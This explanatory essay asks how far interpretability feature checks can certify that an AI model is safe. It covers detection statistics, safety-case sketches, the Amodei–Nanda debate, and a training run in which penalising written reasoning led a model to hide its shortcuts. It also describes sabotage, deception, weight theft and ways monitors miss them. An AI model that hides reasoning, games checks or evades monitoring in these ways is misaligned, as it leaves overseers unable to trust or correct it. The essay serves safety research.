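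A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone can plan the most important breakthroughs this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. This is a fair objection to a whole field adopting the approach, but it applies less to a developer who has to decide whether to release a particular model next month and needs whichever tool works now.

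Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, whereas DeepMind's had much to do with which methods had worked. Lindsey cites the poor generalisation of alignment training, the worry that models will do more of their reasoning unseen, and recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

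To investigate such incidents, developers often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they need to explain the causes to the public. The team's current work therefore includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its source, and basic research on how models think and generalise. Investigations of incidents usually begin without a specific target, so a probe is of little use until another tool suggests what to look for.

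## What a clean feature report can certify

A developer deciding whether to release a new model may have no incident to investigate, only a clean report, meaning the feature check ran and raised no warning. A clean report is much harder to interpret than a warning.

A warning identifies a latent and the texts on which it was active. People can read those texts, steer with the latent and write new prompts to see whether the model misbehaves, so they have a fair chance of discovering a false warning. A clean report identifies nothing to investigate, and it looks the same whether the model is sound or the check missed a problem.

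The invented check from earlier catches 60% of serious flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Suppose this time that only 2% of models, or 20 out of 1,000, have a serious flaw.

| Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 98 | 10.9% |
| Clean report | 8 | 882 | 0.9% |

The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if flawed / chance of the result if sound)

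Before the check, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A clean report multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44, so it cuts them by a little more than half.

Investigating an alarm can also produce better evidence. If investigators confirm 80% of the real flaws and 5% of the false alarms, about two thirds of the confirmed cases will be real. After a clean report, the developer can only run another check. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, a second clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 0.9% to 0.4%. But if both dictionaries lacked the same latents, the eight flawed models that passed the first check would all pass the second, and the chance of a flaw would be 1.0%, no lower than after the first report.

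### Where the 60% comes from

Developers can measure a detection rate only on models whose flaws they know, which usually means model organisms. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in such models, so the detection rate for a real flaw could be much lower. The table holds the false alarm rate at 10% and varies only the detection rate.

| Detection rate for the real flaw | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
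|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.2% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, the check flags flawed and sound models equally often, so its result gives no information about whether a model is flawed. The developer would see the same clean report in every row. If the developer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 60% or 10%, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is about 1.5%, which means this uncertainty has halved the benefit of the check.

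For deception, this doubt is hard to remove. Smith and colleagues point out that a reflex that misleads people and a deliberate plan to do so may have little in common inside a model, so a detector could catch every case of one and miss the other. They think model organisms are promising, but establishing what a fine-tuned model believes and wants is about as hard as it is for any other model.

A strict standard also requires many test cases. If no more than 1 in 1,000 models with clean reports can be flawed, the check would have to catch about 96% of flawed models. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch 67 flawed models in a row, and their flaws would have to be representative of those that occur in practice.

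Even then, the fourth premise, that the result holds on inputs nobody tested, would need separate support. Suppose a check gives no warnings in 1,000 test conversations. At 95% confidence, the true rate of warnings could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and that limit applies only if the test conversations resemble real ones. A developer can avoid some of this extrapolation by running the check on every conversation while the model is in use, as Anthropic proposed in its sketch of how interpretability might support a safety case.

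### How interpretability was to enter a safety case

Safety cases come from fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and the chemical industry, where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety assurance as establishing confidence that risk has been reduced enough, and argues that safety cases for AI alignment should draw on those fields' methods. A safety case makes a claim about a system in a particular setting, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence is a clean feature report, the case must explain why a dangerous model would have been unlikely to produce one.

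UK AISI has distinguished two ways of using interpretability in a safety case. One is to detect misalignment, with red-team exercises or other evidence to show how accurate the detection is. The other is to help remove misalignment. Neither is common so far. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which reviews the literature, lists six core sources for evidence about a model's mechanisms and more than two dozen for evidence from testing its behaviour.

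*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), posted on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, describes three hypothetical safety arguments. ASL-4 was Anthropic's category for models that might, for example, enable catastrophic cyberattacks or do AI research on their own. The sketches address sabotage, including the possibility that a model deliberately undermines its own evaluation.

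| Sketch | Why a catastrophe would be unlikely | Claims it needs | Still unmet in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Sabotage would activate features that the developer monitors | The developer can find these features, and sabotage cannot happen without them | Both claims |
| AI control | Safeguards would stop even a model that attempted sabotage | Test attacks are at least as dangerous as real ones, and people respond to warnings in time | No public evidence that any developer has shown both |
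| Incentives | Training did not reward deceptive reasoning | A private scratchpad reveals the reasoning that matters, and the result carries over from training to use | Written reasoning has become harder to rely on |

The control sketch does not need a feature dictionary, because weaker, trusted models can review what the stronger one does. The incentives sketch gives the model a scratchpad that the reward model cannot see, and compares the rewards for answers with and without deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad. A commenter on *Three Sketches* objects that the model might reason deceptively in both cases but write the reasoning down in only one.

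The interpretability sketch makes the strongest claim about features. It requires that a model be unable to sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering feature-based monitoring. If "high concern" features, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, were active more than a handful of times during use, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

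That rule allows hardly any false alarms. If a model has ten million conversations and a handful means five, the features can be wrongly active in at most one conversation in two million. Goldowsky-Dill asks in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find such features, since a dictionary generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training text, and these must hardly ever be active in ordinary use. A developer could train the dictionary on the base model, on transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, or on a model steered to behave badly. Each option works only if the features keep their meaning in the released model.

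A defender of the sketch could agree that this is an open problem and suggest combining features, for instance by raising an alarm when a harmful-plan feature is active and features attributing the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This should reduce false alarms from novels, but a flaw could go unnoticed if the model treated a real situation as fiction, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done in some tests.

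The claim that sabotage cannot happen without the features is even harder to support. The sketch proposes testing this by suppressing a feature in a model organism and checking whether the sabotage stops. A commenter on *Three Sketches* doubts that this can give high confidence, because other features, or mechanisms that are not features, might produce sabotage in another model. Backup latents for refusal show that a model can produce the same behaviour in more than one way.

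Another commenter is more optimistic. If one feature proved necessary in every case across a diverse and realistic set of organisms, and researchers had found it without much searching on those cases, the commenter would be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt. With good follow-up, that would cut the risk more than fivefold. But the commenter thinks such a feature is unlikely to turn up and worries about false alarms.

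The sketch proposed to validate the method on three model organisms. Even if the method caught all three, its true detection rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. A third commenter guesses that the monitoring would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely on the real model. Three successes cannot support a claim that sabotage would always trigger an alarm.

Grosse concedes that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". No public evidence since then has closed the gaps in the interpretability sketch, and the deception latents were inactive in the Secret Agenda game, which suggests that the gaps are still large.

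### What Anthropic wrote instead

Anthropic published its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as a "risk report" rather than a "safety case". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that in other fields, "safety case" implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics on failures, which AI safety does not have. Anthropic called a complete affirmative case for a model's alignment "uncharted territory".

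The company had considered basing the argument on three independent claims: that the model could not carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Bowman says this did not quite work, because current models are capable of "quite scary things" without monitoring, and no frontier developer had all the infrastructure for a compelling argument about control.

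The argument about intentions almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model act out of character. The fourth premise matters here too, because a feature report may accurately describe a thousand ordinary conversations without showing what happens in the unusual one where the model's character changes.

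The resulting 60-page report set out nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own parameters or tampering with safety research. It used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that the risk from each was low. An internal review team and METR disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion that the overall risk was very low.

This structure suits feature checks better than the 2024 sketch did. A latent might support a claim about one pathway, while monitoring and computer security support claims about others, so the argument does not fail if the dictionary misses something. Bowman says the team also learned from the exercise where an interpretability method it had not prioritised could strengthen the argument.

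According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's newer policy, the reports appear every three to six months, separately from model releases, and do not block a release. A clean feature check can therefore lower Anthropic's published estimate of a risk, but it is not a certificate that a model needs before release.

### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's objection

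The best-known case for something stronger is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It proposes a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

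Amodei argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception because a deceptive model would try to behave well, just as a terrorist would probably deny being one. The case for optimism is that progress has been fast, since researchers had recently learned to identify millions of concepts in a model and to trace some of the steps by which the model combined them. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable diagnostic tool within 5 to 10 years, and says Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

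*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) responds to an argument for interpretability that Nanda once accepted. He agrees that outputs can mislead, but thinks people who make this argument hold internal evidence to a lower standard. Current tools miss some features and misread others, and researchers have no complete list of a model's true features to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. If a search finds no mechanism for deception, it is therefore hard to know whether it covered enough of the model.

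Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or output tests to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, where highly reliable means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either. He would still use interpretability alongside other safeguards, because even a weak signal helps if it fails in different cases from the others. The second check in the earlier example shows why that condition matters.

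Amodei and Nanda disagree less about today's tools than the titles of their pieces suggest. Amodei acknowledges that the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were probably a small fraction of the total. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is not. They disagree about whether the tools will keep improving until what they miss no longer matters.

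Amodei and Nanda also have different standards. A check that consistently caught 60% of problems would arguably meet Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting "most" of them, yet it would miss 400 times as many as one that caught 99.9%. That goal could therefore be met without providing the assurance that Nanda considers unattainable.

So far, Nanda's forecast looks better, since latents explained little of how training had changed Claude Mythos Preview. But Amodei's bet runs until at least 2030. Nanda also allows that large numbers of automated researchers could change the outcome, for example by inspecting every latent in detail.

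A commenter replying to Nanda proposes a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood, which would exclude any deception hidden in the rest. Another commenter objects that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda adds that a reconstruction from SAE latents may carry information nobody has understood, for instance in the latents' exact values. The proposal would at least give developers something to test, since a partial model that performed badly would show that the explanation had left out something important.

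### When training responds to the check

Another reply is that a model's activations may be more faithful than its outputs, because developers train commercial models hard to sound friendly. This advantage depends on the fifth premise, that the check stays informative once training responds to it. If developers also train on the activations, they put the same kind of pressure on the internal evidence.

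Google measured how such pressure affected written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during this run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results.

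| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that tend to indicate shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model openly discussed fewer shortcuts, but nothing in its solutions suggested that it was taking fewer. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the solution measure, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 46 of those 126 unmentioned, compared with 11 of the original 100. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

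According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although this compares only two runs.

The result is an analogy for feature checks, but there are reasons to expect features to behave differently. Written reasoning is model output, so training can change the words directly. A latent may be part of the computation that causes the behaviour, so weakening it could weaken the behaviour too. But a latent that only accompanies the behaviour could fade while the behaviour remains.

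The closest direct evidence is BLOCK-EM, where a penalty on latents held back emergent misalignment, but the misalignment appeared when fine-tuning continued for much longer. So training on features can help, but the targeted features can also stop being a reliable measure of whether the training worked.

Both effects can occur together. In the opening example, suppose the developer retrains all 110 flagged models until they pass. Retraining repairs six of the 12 flawed ones, while the other six remain flawed but are no longer flagged. The number of flawed models among the 1,000 falls from 20 to 14, but all 1,000 now have clean reports, so a clean report no longer distinguishes one model from another. Among the 110 retrained models, 5.5% are flawed, six times the share among those that passed the first time. Anyone reading a clean report therefore needs to know how many attempts it took and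 what the developer changed between them.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Amodei proposes treating interpretability as a test set for alignment, an idea that Templeton and colleagues had raised in 2024. Developers would be very hesitant to train production models directly on features. They would also avoid using the test too often during one training run, because each result they act on passes some information about the test into training. *Three Sketches* likewise includes not training on features that a safety case relies on among its common precautions.

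The two restrictions differ in strength because each pass-or-fail result gives the developer at most one bit of information, while a penalty on latents can influence training at every token. A detailed report that names the active latents falls between the two, since the developer can use it to choose new training data.

The proposal has a drawback, because a developer who never acts on a warning gains nothing from it. It would be irresponsible to find a dangerous flaw and leave it in place to keep the test valid. Developers could use some latents for training and reserve others for the final test, but the two groups may not be independent. Latents from the same dictionary can represent overlapping features, and even a separate dictionary may miss the same features.

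It therefore makes sense to also reserve a different kind of evidence, such as new behavioural tests or a probe that played no part in training. When a reserved check raises a warning, the developer should look for the cause before retraining. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to badly translated training examples. Correcting such examples addresses a cause that people can inspect, whereas training until the warning disappears may leave the cause in place. The developer then needs to test the repair with a check that did not guide it.
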